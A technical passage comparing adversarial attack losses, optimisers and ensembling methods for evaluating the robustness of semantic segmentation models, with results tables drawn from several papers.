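$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(e_y\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+e_y).$$

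Here $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 for the correct class, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m) = \sum_k q_k\log(q_k/m_k)$. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has an upper limit, which is log 2, or about 0.69. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$w_a = \tfrac12\, p_y \log\!\Big(1+\frac{1}{p_y}\Big),$$

which goes to zero with $p_y$. The weight is 0.336 at $p_y = 0.9$ and 0.023 at $p_y = 0.01$. The correct pixel ends up with about one and a half times the influence of the wrong one, a much gentler correction than CosPGD's.

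Croce and colleagues call the vanishing gradient "completely undesired" for image classification, because a loss with this property can hardly change a confident wrong prediction. That is a serious fault in training, and their new losses gave no improvement over cross-entropy in adversarial training of segmentation models. The vanishing gradient would do no harm in an untargeted attack on a classifier, since a confident wrong prediction means the attack has already succeeded.

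With one label per image, the weight multiplies the whole gradient by a single positive number, and PGD keeps only the gradient's signs. Cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon therefore produce the same steps against a classifier, apart from rounding differences. CosPGD does too if its weights are held fixed. These losses produce different steps only when one perturbation has to change the predictions for many labels, so comparing them on classifiers, however thoroughly, wouldn't help a tester choose one for segmentation.

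### TsallisPGD

Matyasko and colleagues replace the choice between fixed weightings with a loss that has an adjustable parameter q, the Tsallis cross-entropy:

$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}.$$

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes cross-entropy. At q = 0 it is $1-p_y$, so the attack lowers the average probability of the correct class, which is a smooth proxy for pixel accuracy. For any q, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,1-q}$. With q = 0, the correctly classified pixel at 0.9 has an influence of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the misclassified pixel at 0.01 has an influence of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The correctly classified pixel therefore has about nine times as much influence as the misclassified one, compared with about a tenth as much under cross-entropy.

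In a two-class task, the pixels with the greatest influence are those at

$$p_y^{\star} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

That is 0.75 for q = −2, 0.5 for q = 0 and 0.33 for q = 0.5. With more classes, the formula gives the peak of a lower bound on the influence.

The next table compares all these losses on a two-class task and adds a pixel that is barely misclassified. Only the proportions within a row matter, because the overall size of the gradient doesn't affect PGD.

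| Loss | Correct pixel, $p_y$ = 0.9 | Just wrong, $p_y$ = 0.45 | Clearly wrong, $p_y$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.990 |
| SegPGD, first iteration | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.075 | 0.138 | 0.248 |
| CosPGD, weight held fixed | 0.099 | 0.348 | 0.010 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.023 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.000001 |
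| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.090 | 0.248 | 0.010 |

CosPGD, Jensen-Shannon and Tsallis with q = 0 all give the most weight to pixels that are barely misclassified, which keeps those pixels from becoming correctly classified again.

To find the best q, Matyasko and colleagues tried six values between −3 and 1 on one robust model per dataset, at three radii each. No single value was best everywhere. On the PIR-AT models for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, the lowest accuracy came from q = 0.5 at 4/255, q = 0 at 8/255 and q = −1 at 12/255. A lower q takes more weight away from misclassified pixels, so this again suggests that an attack can neglect them when the radius is large. The pattern didn't hold on a Cityscapes model tested at three much smaller radii, where q = −2, −1 and −1 gave the lowest accuracy. The best q also depended on the metric, as on that model at 0.25/255, where q = −2 gave the lowest accuracy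 but q = 0 gave the lowest mIoU.

Their attack, TsallisPGD, therefore increases q linearly from −2 to 1 during the run. They chose this range from six candidates, using images not included in the final test. The attack first targets correctly classified pixels with confidence around 0.75, then shifts towards less confident ones, and uses plain cross-entropy only at the end.

Changing q during the attack also changes the scale of the loss. For a pixel whose true class has probability 0.5, $L_q$ is 0.29 with q = −2 and 0.69 with q = 1, so the loss can rise while the image stays the same. Auto-PGD would count this as progress, so an implementation should compare images with one fixed q.

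In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend what looks like the opposite order. They start by attacking correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, then raise this threshold. They found that attacking only the pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect.

The two approaches are more similar than they sound. With q = −2, a pixel's influence peaks at $p_y = 0.75$, below Song and colleagues' threshold, and at 0.99 it is less than a tenth of the peak. At exactly 1, the influence is zero under any of these losses, because the factor $1-p_y$ is zero. The threshold also rises so fast, to 0.91 after one iteration and 0.996 after five, that Song and colleagues' attack soon becomes a masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects.

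Song and colleagues report that their attack gives lower mIoU than PGD, SegPGD or CosPGD at every number of iterations they tried, up to 50. They didn't compare it with masked cross-entropy or TsallisPGD, and the models they attacked appear to be ordinary ones. Any good attack eventually breaks such models at their radius of 8/255, so the comparison mostly measures how quickly each attack succeeds.

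### Comparing losses under equal conditions

Croce and colleagues reported that the Jensen-Shannon loss lowered pixel accuracy more than SegPGD in 15 of 18 cases and more than CosPGD in all 18. But they optimised their own losses with Auto-PGD and a radius that shrinks during the run, while they ran SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD and a fixed step size. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the loss and how much from the optimiser.

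Matyasko and colleagues gave every loss the same optimiser, 300 iterations and one random start, so their results can be used to compare the losses. They tested seven models at three radii each (21 settings) and ranked the six attacks in each setting from 1 (strongest) to 6. The last three columns give pixel accuracy in % on the tiny PIR-AT model.

| Loss | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
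|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 53.1 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 89.2 | 73.8 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 |

Cross-entropy is clearly the worst choice. Jensen-Shannon's advantage over SegPGD mostly disappears with the better optimiser. At 12/255, Croce and colleagues had measured 38.6% for Jensen-Shannon and 45.3% for SegPGD on what appears to be the same model. SegPGD now reaches 35.9% and is the stronger of the two.

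CosPGD improved even more, from 56.6% to 34.6%, and the optimiser may explain only part of this. Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of CosPGD after consulting its inventors. It computed the weights with a sigmoid, which maps each logit separately to a number between 0 and 1, whereas the published attack uses the softmax. If all of a pixel's logits are well above zero, every sigmoid is close to 1, and the weight is about $1/\sqrt K$ whether the pixel is classified correctly or not. The attack then reduces to plain cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues' CosPGD results on the PIR-AT models are in fact close to what Matyasko and colleagues got with cross-entropy.

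TsallisPGD had the lowest accuracy, alone or tied, in 16 of the 21 settings and the lowest mIoU in 13, but its lead was often small. At 8/255 on the tiny PIR-AT model, it was 0.2 points ahead of SegPGD. When Croce and colleagues repeated their attacks on that model with three random seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy was between 0.1 and 0.4 points. Average ranks don't show how small these leads are, because they count a win by 0.1 points the same as a win by 10. TsallisPGD also clearly lost in some settings. On the DDC-AT model for Cityscapes at 1/255, it left 4.1% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for masked cross-entropy and 3.0% for CosPGD.

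This comparison comes from the paper that introduced TsallisPGD, and nobody else seems to have repeated it yet. TsallisPGD is still the most sensible default for a single attack on pixel accuracy, since it needs no more compute than the other losses and was never far behind the best. Masked cross-entropy is a reasonable second choice at large radii. The leading losses differ only slightly, which suggests that a tester gains more by running two of them than by searching for the best one.

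### A loss for mIoU

All these losses count every pixel equally, so they suit pixel accuracy better than mIoU. Since an attack can't climb pooled mIoU directly, Croce and colleagues use an upper bound on it. For one class c with $N_c$ pixels in the whole test set, leaving the false positives out of the denominator can only make the fraction larger:

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c+FN_c} \;\le\; \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c} = \frac{TP_c}{N_c}.$$

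The last fraction is the share of the class's pixels that the model labels correctly. Averaging over the K classes and splitting the true positives by image n gives

$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac1K\sum_{n}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{TP_{cn}}{N_c}.$$

The right-hand side is the class-balanced accuracy. It is a sum over images, so the attacker can lower it one image at a time. Each correct pixel of class c counts $1/N_c$, and the balanced masked cross-entropy uses this as the pixel's weight:

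$$L_{\text{MCE-Bal}} = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb 1\big[\arg\max_k z_k = y\big]\cdot(-\log p_y).$$

Croce and colleagues take the pixel counts from the training images, to avoid using information from the test set.

These weights differ a lot. On PASCAL VOC, the background covers 74% of the validation pixels, and the 20 object classes average 1.3% each. If the training images have similar proportions, a pixel of an average object class gets 57 times the weight of a background pixel.

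Croce and colleagues compared five single attacks, and the balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU in 15 of 18 cases, counting ties. On the tiny PIR-AT model at 12/255, it reduced mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the unbalanced loss. But it reduced pixel accuracy less, to 36.9% instead of 31.5%. At 4/255, the balanced loss was the weaker attack on both metrics.

Matyasko and colleagues left the balanced loss out of their comparison, so TsallisPGD's average rank of 1.57 for mIoU is less impressive than it looks. On the three PIR-AT models that appear in both papers, the balanced loss reached a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of nine settings. At 8/255 on ADE20K, for example, the balanced loss reduced mIoU to 5.3% on one model and 5.6% on the other, compared with 7.1% and 7.6% for TsallisPGD. The test conditions were similar but perhaps not identical. Neither group reports multiplying the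 Tsallis loss by $1/N_y$, which would be an obvious next step.

The bound also has a weakness, because it ignores false positives. In the earlier example of ten pixels, with seven of road, two of car and one of pedestrian, the model began with an mIoU of 0.792. If the attack changes one correct road pixel to car, mIoU falls to 0.694. If it changes that pixel to pedestrian instead, mIoU falls to 0.583, because one false positive halves the IoU of a class with only one pixel. Class-balanced accuracy falls from 0.833 to 0.786 in both cases. An attack that steered pixels towards rare classes might therefore lower mIoU further than one using the balanced loss.

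### DLR and the nine target classes

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use losses other than cross-entropy. Two of these, targeted APGD and targeted FAB, use gradients and are hard to adapt to segmentation.

The DLR loss of Croce and Hein divides by the difference between the largest and the third-largest logit, so it needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs four. Neither form works for binary segmentation, such as separating a tumour from healthy tissue. Cross-entropy and all the variants above work with two classes.

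Even with enough classes, DLR shares the main fault of cross-entropy. For a correct pixel it lies between −1 and 0, but for a wrong pixel it has no upper limit. For example, a wrong pixel with the logits (5, 4.9, 4.8, 0), where the last belongs to the correct class, has a DLR of (5 − 0)/(5 − 4.8) = 25. If the attack halves the gap between the first and third logits, the loss rises to 50 but the label is still wrong. A correct pixel with the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) has a DLR of −0.5 and needs a rise of just over 0.5 to flip. The first change would therefore increase a loss summed over pixels far more than the second.

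A mask would remove this incentive. DLR is zero exactly at the decision boundary, so using min(DLR, 0) would also avoid the sudden drop that masked cross-entropy has there, though flipped pixels could still return to the correct class. None of the comparisons by Croce, Agnihotri, Matyasko and their colleagues includes DLR in any form, so its strength on segmentation models remains an open question.

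One segmentation attack does use it, but for a different purpose. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, search for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of an image's pixels wrong. Their attack, ALMA prox, imposes one constraint per pixel, with DLR in the sign-flipped form that *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced:

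$$\text{DLR}^+ = \frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} < 0.$$

A penalty rises while a constraint is unmet and levels off once the pixel is wrong. For the wrong pixel above, with a DLR⁺ of −25, the penalty's slope is at most 1/676 of its slope at the boundary. Rony and colleagues' method therefore also reduces the influence of pixels that are already wrong.

Croce and colleagues compared ALMA prox with Auto-PGD on the masked loss, using 160 PASCAL VOC images and the same 99% threshold. The attacks performed about equally well on an ordinary model. On a PIR-AT model at 32/255, Auto-PGD succeeded on every image, while ALMA prox failed on 77%. The comparison isn't a fair test of DLR because the attacks also differ in their optimiser and goal.

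AutoAttack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which is also difficult to apply to segmentation because each pixel has its own ranking. The highest-scoring wrong class may be pavement for a road pixel and building for a sky pixel.

The tester could choose one target class for the whole image. Croce and colleagues show such attacks on an ordinary ADE20K model, where a perturbation of 2/255 turns the entire label map into grass or sky. But if sky covers 60% of a photograph, even a completely successful attack with sky as its target leaves that 60% correct. Alternatively, each pixel's target could be its second-ranked class in one run, its third-ranked class in the next, and so on. The attack would then have to produce a patchwork of labels, which may be hard because neighbouring predictions depend on much the same part of the image.

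FAB is the hardest attack to use with many pixels. Rony and colleagues exclude it from the attacks that testers can adapt to segmentation because it projects the image onto an estimated decision boundary. A segmentation model has a separate boundary for every pixel, which means more than two million for a full Cityscapes image of 2048 × 1024. FAB would need to compute a gradient for each boundary and then find a point beyond nearly all of them at once. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB of memory just to compute the gradients of the logits with respect to the image for one large network at this resolution.

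## Setting step size, radius and iterations for segmentation

Auto-PGD needs fewer changes for segmentation than any other part of AutoAttack. It works with any loss that has a gradient and any set of allowed perturbations it can project onto, whether the model predicts one label per image or half a million. Croce and colleagues kept its momentum and its rule for halving the step size, but they ran it for 300 iterations instead of 100 and started the radius at twice the permitted value, shrinking it during the run.

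### A shrinking radius

In early experiments, Croce and colleagues noticed that Auto-PGD sometimes got stuck on segmentation models whatever loss they used. They ruled out masked gradients as the cause, since accuracy fell to zero once they made the radius large enough. They therefore let the attack begin with a larger radius. In a run of T iterations, the radius at iteration t is

$$\epsilon_t = \begin{cases} 2\epsilon & t \le 0.3\,T\\ 1.5\,\epsilon & 0.3\,T < t \le 0.6\,T\\ \epsilon & t > 0.6\,T. \end{cases}$$

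With 300 iterations and a permitted radius of 8 colour steps, the attack runs 90 iterations at a radius of 16, 90 at 12 and 120 at 8. Each time the radius shrinks, the attack projects its image onto the smaller ball and continues from there. For example, a red value that starts at 120 might reach 135 in the first 90 iterations. The first projection pulls it back to 132 and the second to 128, while a value that had only moved to 125 stays there. The final image is always inside the permitted ball, so the score is still a valid upper bound on robustness.

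Starting outside the ball helps because the attack has more room there to flip pixels whose gradients conflict. Some of these pixels return to the correct class after the projection, but every colour value stays shifted in the direction the attack moved it, which is usually a better starting point than a random one. This is a heuristic, since the best image at 2ε may lie in quite a different direction from the best image at ε. Croce and Hein had already used a similar scheme, with the same 3:3:4 split of the iterations, on classifiers under the ℓ1 threat model, which limits the sum of the absolute changes.

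Croce and colleagues compared three ways of using 300 iterations on the tiny PIR-AT model for PASCAL VOC: one run at a constant radius, three random starts of 100 iterations each, and one run with the shrinking radius. They tried each with three losses, at 8/255 and 12/255. The shrinking radius gave the lowest mIoU in every case and the lowest accuracy in almost every case, and its advantage was largest at 12/255. The constant-radius run had all 300 iterations inside the permitted ball, while the shrinking-radius run had only 120, but the extra iterations didn't make up for the constant-radius run's worse start.

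The evidence for the schedule comes from a single model and doesn't cover small radii. At a radius of 4/255, the six losses that Matyasko and colleagues compared on that model all ended between 88.7% and 89.2% accuracy, so there is little left to gain.

### How much of the gain came from the optimiser

Papers that introduce an attack often change the loss and the optimiser together. On the tiny PIR-AT model at 12/255, Croce and colleagues reported 31.5% accuracy under their masked cross-entropy, against 45.3% under SegPGD and 56.6% under CosPGD. But they used the better optimiser only with their own losses. According to their supplement, they ran the two older attacks as plain PGD, with 300 iterations and a fixed step size.

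At a radius of 12/255, that step was 0.006, or about 1.5 colour levels. Auto-PGD begins with a step of twice the radius, which would be 24 colour levels even without the larger initial radius. Croce and colleagues chose the fixed steps with a small search at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the other radii, so they never tuned the step at 12/255, where their new losses showed the largest gains.

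Matyasko and colleagues later ran every loss with Auto-PGD and the shrinking radius, on what appear to be the same models. The table compares pixel accuracies (%) from both papers. UPerNet and Segmenter are segmentation architectures, and the UPerNet for VOC is the tiny PIR-AT model.

| PIR-AT model | Radius | SegPGD, fixed step | SegPGD, Auto-PGD | Masked cross-entropy, Croce and colleagues | Masked cross-entropy, Matyasko and colleagues |
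|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, VOC | 4/255 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| | 8/255 | 74.2 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| | 12/255 | 45.3 | 35.9 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | 4/255 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.0 |
| | 8/255 | 28.5 | 28.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| | 12/255 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 4/255 | 57.3 | 55.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| | 8/255 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| | 12/255 | 17.4 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.8 |

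Both groups ran masked cross-entropy with the same optimiser, so it serves as a control. Its scores differ by at most 0.7 points between the papers, which suggests that the larger differences for SegPGD come from the optimiser rather than the models or images.

On the VOC model at 12/255, masked cross-entropy beat SegPGD by 13.8 points in the first paper but by only 4.4 in the second, so about two thirds of the reported gain came from the optimiser. On the Segmenter model at the same radius, the lead shrank from 6.9 points to 0.6, so about nine tenths came from the optimiser. On the UPerNet for ADE20K, the lead stayed at just under 2 points.

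The extrapolated step size can't be the only reason, because SegPGD also improved by 4.2 points on the Segmenter model at 8/255, one of the two radii in the search. Matyasko and colleagues replaced plain PGD and added the shrinking radius at the same time, so their results don't show which change mattered more.

CosPGD improved by 22 points on the VOC model at 12/255, but this is weak evidence about the optimiser because the pixel weights changed too. The first version may have been in effect plain cross-entropy, which left 53.1% with the better optimiser. If so, the optimiser explains only about 3.5 of the 22 points, and the corrected weights explain the rest.

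That 53.1% also shows that a good optimiser can't rescue a bad loss, since SegPGD had left less with plain PGD.

### Projected Adam

Halmosi and colleagues use another optimiser, which they call PAdam, for projected Adam. Adam is a common method for training neural networks, and it gives each colour value its own step size. It keeps a running average m of each value's gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient. In the variant that Halmosi and colleagues chose, called AMSGrad, one iteration is

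$$m^t = \beta_1 m^{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g^t, \qquad v^t = \beta_2 v^{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g^t)^2,$$

$$\hat v^t = \max(\hat v^{t-1}, v^t), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\frac{m^t}{\sqrt{\hat v^t}}\right),$$

where β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1 that set how slowly the averages change. They used a step size α of 2/255 and 200 iterations, with a constant radius.

If a red value's gradient stays the same across iterations, the fraction approaches 1 and the value moves by about 2 colour steps, as it would under PGD. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays close to zero and the value hardly moves. Auto-PGD also reduces its steps when the search oscillates, but for the whole image at once and only at its checkpoints.

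Halmosi and colleagues ran PAdam with cross-entropy and with a loss that lowers the cosine similarity between the logits of the whole image and the correct label map. They also ran Auto-PGD with the shrinking radius. The table shows pixel accuracy in % at a radius of 8/255. (In their supplement, the row labels don't match the numbers, so the values here follow the order that agrees with the table in the main paper.)

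| Model | Unattacked | PAdam, cross-entropy | PAdam, cosine | Auto-PGD, Jensen-Shannon | Auto-PGD, masked cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, ordinary training, Cityscapes | 93.1 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| PSPNet, half adversarial (PGD), VOC | 91.2 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| DeepLabv3, fully adversarial (PGD), Cityscapes | 84.7 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 51.9 |
| DeepLabv3, fully adversarial (SegPGD), Cityscapes | 84.0 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
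| Tiny PIR-AT, VOC | 92.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 74.0 | 74.1 |

PAdam with the cosine loss is very good at breaking models with little robustness. It left 0% on the ordinary model and was the strongest single attack on the half adversarial one. Much of this must be due to the loss, since the same optimiser with cross-entropy left 15.7% and 11.2% on the two models.

PAdam is unreliable on more robust models. Two of the DeepLabv3 networks in the table differ only in the attack that generated their training images. PAdam with cross-entropy was slightly stronger than Auto-PGD on one and 15 points weaker on the other. On the tiny PIR-AT model, it was more than six points weaker.

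The PAdam and Auto-PGD columns use different losses, so they don't compare the optimisers directly. Matyasko and colleagues provide a closer comparison by running Auto-PGD with plain cross-entropy on the tiny PIR-AT model at the same radius. Auto-PGD left 77.2%, and PAdam left 80.8%. The two groups prepared the images differently, but that probably matters little, since both measured 74.0% for Auto-PGD with the Jensen-Shannon loss. PAdam also had 100 fewer iterations, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

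Auto-PGD with the shrinking radius is therefore the better default, and PAdam is useful as a second check. Nobody seems to have combined PAdam with the shrinking radius or with the best segmentation losses.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

In AutoAttack, FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the prediction wrong. Three segmentation attacks have a similar goal:

- ALMA prox, by Rony and colleagues, looks for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of the pixels wrong. It alternates between a step that flips pixels and a step that shrinks the perturbation.
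- PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent), by Matyasko and Chau, also alternates between two such steps but solves the problem with a different optimiser. It began as an attack on classifiers, and Rony and colleagues adapted it to segmentation by adding a constraint for each pixel.
- DAG (dense adversary generation), by Xie and colleagues, follows the gradient of the pixels that are still correct and stops when none are left or the iterations run out. It doesn't minimise the perturbation explicitly, but it stops adding to it once it has succeeded.

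The shrinking step in ALMA prox uses a proximal operator. For the ℓ∞ norm, this operator lowers the largest changes to a common level and leaves the others alone, since reducing those would not lower the norm. Suppose the attack has changed three colour values by 10, 7 and 2 steps, and the operator may remove 3 steps in total. The changes become 7, 7 and 2. If it removes another 3, they become 5.5, 5.5 and 2.

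None of these attacks knows the permitted radius. That is harmless in AutoAttack, where FAB's result either fits inside the ball and counts as a success or doesn't count. In segmentation, partial damage counts too, so Halmosi and colleagues reduced any perturbation that was too large to the radius and scored the result. They again report pixel accuracy in % at 8/255, and for DAG they tried two step sizes:

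| Model | Unattacked | ALMA prox | PDPGD | DAG, step 0.001 | DAG, step 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, ordinary training, Cityscapes | 93.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| PSPNet, half adversarial (PGD), VOC | 91.2 | 7.4 | 35.7 | 72.6 | 63.5 |
| DeepLabv3, fully adversarial (PGD), Cityscapes | 84.7 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Tiny PIR-AT, VOC | 92.8 | 90.6 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

ALMA prox reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to just under 1%, as expected from an attack that aims to get 99% of pixels misclassified. It lowered the fully adversarial model's accuracy by only 2.3 points, while Auto-PGD lowered it by more than 30.

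A likely reason for this failure is that the attack has to go far outside the permitted ball to fool a robust model. If ALMA prox needs 24 colour steps to make 99% of the pixels wrong, it will use all 24, even if a different perturbation of 8 steps would have flipped half the pixels. Reducing the 24 steps to 8 afterwards may undo most of those errors.

The way Halmosi and colleagues reduce the perturbation probably makes this worse. Their formula scales every change by the same factor, so a change of 24 steps becomes 8 and a change of 6 becomes 2. Clipping each value separately would also reduce the 24 to 8 but would leave the 6 unchanged. Clipping alone is unlikely to be enough, though. The shrinking-radius method of Croce and colleagues also moves an image from a larger ball into a smaller one, but it then uses 40% of its iterations to recover the attack strength this loses. A tester could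 similarly clip the result of ALMA prox and continue from there with Auto-PGD.

Minimum-perturbation attacks are more useful for finding how small a perturbation is enough. One run on each image gives the share of images that the attack breaks at every radius, whereas Auto-PGD needs a new run for each radius. Halmosi and colleagues found that ALMA prox was clearly the best choice for models that fail under small perturbations, while other attacks improved the results at larger ones. This fits the earlier comparison by Croce and colleagues, in which Auto-PGD clearly beat ALMA prox only on the robust model, with 300 iterations to ALMA prox's 500. For measuring pixel accuracy at a fixed radius on an adversarially trained model, these three attacks add very little.

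### Checking that the attack has converged

A tester should first check whether more iterations lower the score. Croce and colleagues ran their ensemble on the tiny PIR-AT model with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 iterations per loss. The attack improved substantially up to 300 iterations, but going from 300 to 500 took two thirds more compute and lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points. That justifies 300 iterations for this model. A new model may need more, which a tester can check by running 300 and 500 iterations on a small sample of images.

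Short attacks can badly overestimate robustness. Gu and colleagues reported 17.0% mIoU at 8/255 for their SegPGD-AT model after 100 iterations of SegPGD. The model isn't public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own version, and a single 300-iteration run of Auto-PGD with the Jensen-Shannon loss reduced its pooled mIoU to 0.4%. Their version did worse on unattacked images, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a difference in training is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

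A plot of accuracy against the number of iterations needs a separate run for each point, because the shrinking radius and Auto-PGD's checkpoints both depend on the total number of iterations. At iteration 100 of a 300-iteration run, the radius is still 1.5ε, so the score isn't a valid result at ε. A 100-iteration run would have reached ε after 60 iterations.

Changing the optimiser or the initial step while keeping the loss is a better test of convergence than a flat curve or a small spread between random seeds. If PAdam or a different initial step finds a clearly lower score on the same images, the original attack hadn't converged. A curve can also flatten because the step size is bad, and runs from every seed can get stuck at about the same score. The SegPGD baseline on the VOC model had 300 iterations, the same number as its successor, and still ended 9.4 points too high at 12/255.

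Testing at larger radii provides another check. As the radius grows, accuracy should eventually approach zero, and it should never rise, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. Under masked cross-entropy, the tiny PIR-AT model's accuracy falls from 89.2% at 4/255 to 31.5% at 12/255, and at 32/255 almost no pixels stay correct.

The tester can also use perturbations found at a larger radius to check the attack at a smaller one. For example, the tester clips the perturbations found at 12/255 to 8/255 and scores them without further optimisation. If they do more damage than the attack run directly at 8/255, that attack missed stronger perturbations within its radius and needs more iterations or a better starting point.

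## Combining several attacks into one worst-case result

An attack that does well on average can still do less damage to some images than a weaker attack would. Testers therefore run several attacks and keep the worst result for each image, as AutoAttack does for classifiers. AutoAttack can stop attacking an image after the first success. But a segmentation attack might leave 40% of an image's pixels correct when another attack could reduce that to 30%, so testers have to run every attack on every image.

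In their segmentation paper, Croce and colleagues run three attacks of 300 iterations each on every image. Each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass, so one image takes 1,800 passes and the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC take 2.6 million. AutoAttack needs about 9,700 passes for an image that withstands all its attacks, but at most 200 if the first attack succeeds. The segmentation attacks always take all 1,800 passes, and each image has more than 200 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

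A tester who only measures pixel accuracy can skip the remaining attacks on an image once every pixel is misclassified. This saves time on ordinary models, but hardly any on robust ones, where some pixels almost always stay correct. The shortcut isn't safe for pooled mIoU, because two attacks that cause every pixel to be misclassified may add false positives to different classes.

### The worst attack for each image

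For pixel accuracy, combining the attacks is simple. The tester takes the lowest accuracy that any attack a reaches on each image and averages over the N images:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_a \text{Acc}\big(A_a(x_n)\big).$$

The same method works for NmIoU, which is also an average over images. It doesn't work for pooled mIoU (CmIoU), the usual metric, because the best choice of attack for one image depends on the model's results on all the other images.

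Suppose a test set has two images, each with 20 pixels of the class "bird". On the second image, the model misses all 20 and adds no false positives, whichever attack the tester uses. On the first image, the tester can choose between attacks A and B:

| Attack on image 1 | Correct bird pixels | False positives | IoU on image 1 | Pooled IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10/20 = 50% | 10/40 = 25% |
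| B | 18 | 20 | 18/40 = 45% | 18/60 = 30% |

B does more damage to the first image, but A gives the lower pooled IoU. Switching from A to B adds 8 to the numerator of the IoU and 20 to its denominator, which lowers the IoU only if it was above 8/20, or 40%. With A, the IoU is 50% on the first image alone, so switching to B lowers it, but the second image brings the pooled IoU down to 25%, so switching to B raises it. If the model had labelled the whole second image correctly, the pooled IoU would be 75% with A and 63% with B, so B would be the better attack.

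With three attacks and 1,449 images, there are 3^1449 possible combinations, a number with almost 700 digits. Croce and colleagues therefore search for a good combination instead of trying them all:

1. Run every attack on every image, and store the true positives, false positives and false negatives of each class.
2. Compute the pooled mIoU of each attack over the whole test set, and assign the attack with the lowest value to all images.
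3. Put the images in random order. For each one, check whether another attack would lower the pooled mIoU, and switch to it if so.
4. Repeat step 3 until a whole round brings no improvement, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

The search needs almost no extra compute because it adds and subtracts stored counts instead of running the model again. In the bird example, it starts with A, finds that B would raise the pooled IoU from 25% to 30%, and stops.

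The search can't end with a higher mean IoU than the best single attack, because it starts there and accepts only improvements. But it can miss an improvement that requires switching two images at once. This can't happen with the IoU of a single class. If no single switch lowers the fraction I/U, then every switch satisfies ΔI ≥ (I/U)·ΔU, where ΔI and ΔU are the changes in the numerator and denominator. Adding several such inequalities gives another of the same form, so no combination of switches lowers the fraction either. This argument doesn't hold for the mean over 21 classes, because one switch can lower the IoU for birds and raise it for boats. Even if the search misses a better combination, its result is still a valid upper bound on robustness.

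Halmosi and colleagues use a simpler rule. For each image, they keep the attack that gives the lowest mIoU, and they use this selection for CmIoU too. In two of their tests on PASCAL VOC, the combined CmIoU was slightly higher than that of the Jensen-Shannon attack alone (6.20% against 6.15%, and 5.37% against 5.34%). The differences are tiny, but a worst-case score should never be higher than the score of any attack it includes. Applying the greedy search to the same attacked images would have prevented this, and might also have lowered their other CmIoU scores.

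With either method, the reported accuracy and mIoU can come from different selections of attacked images, so an attacker who must choose one altered version of each image may not reach both scores at once.

### What the ensemble adds

Croce and colleagues' Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs Auto-PGD with the shrinking radius once for each of three losses: the masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The next table gives the pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU (in %) of the tiny PIR-AT model for PASCAL VOC.

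| Attack | 4/255: accuracy, mIoU | 8/255: accuracy, mIoU | 12/255: accuracy, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2, 65.9 | 74.0, 40.6 | 31.5, 10.3 |
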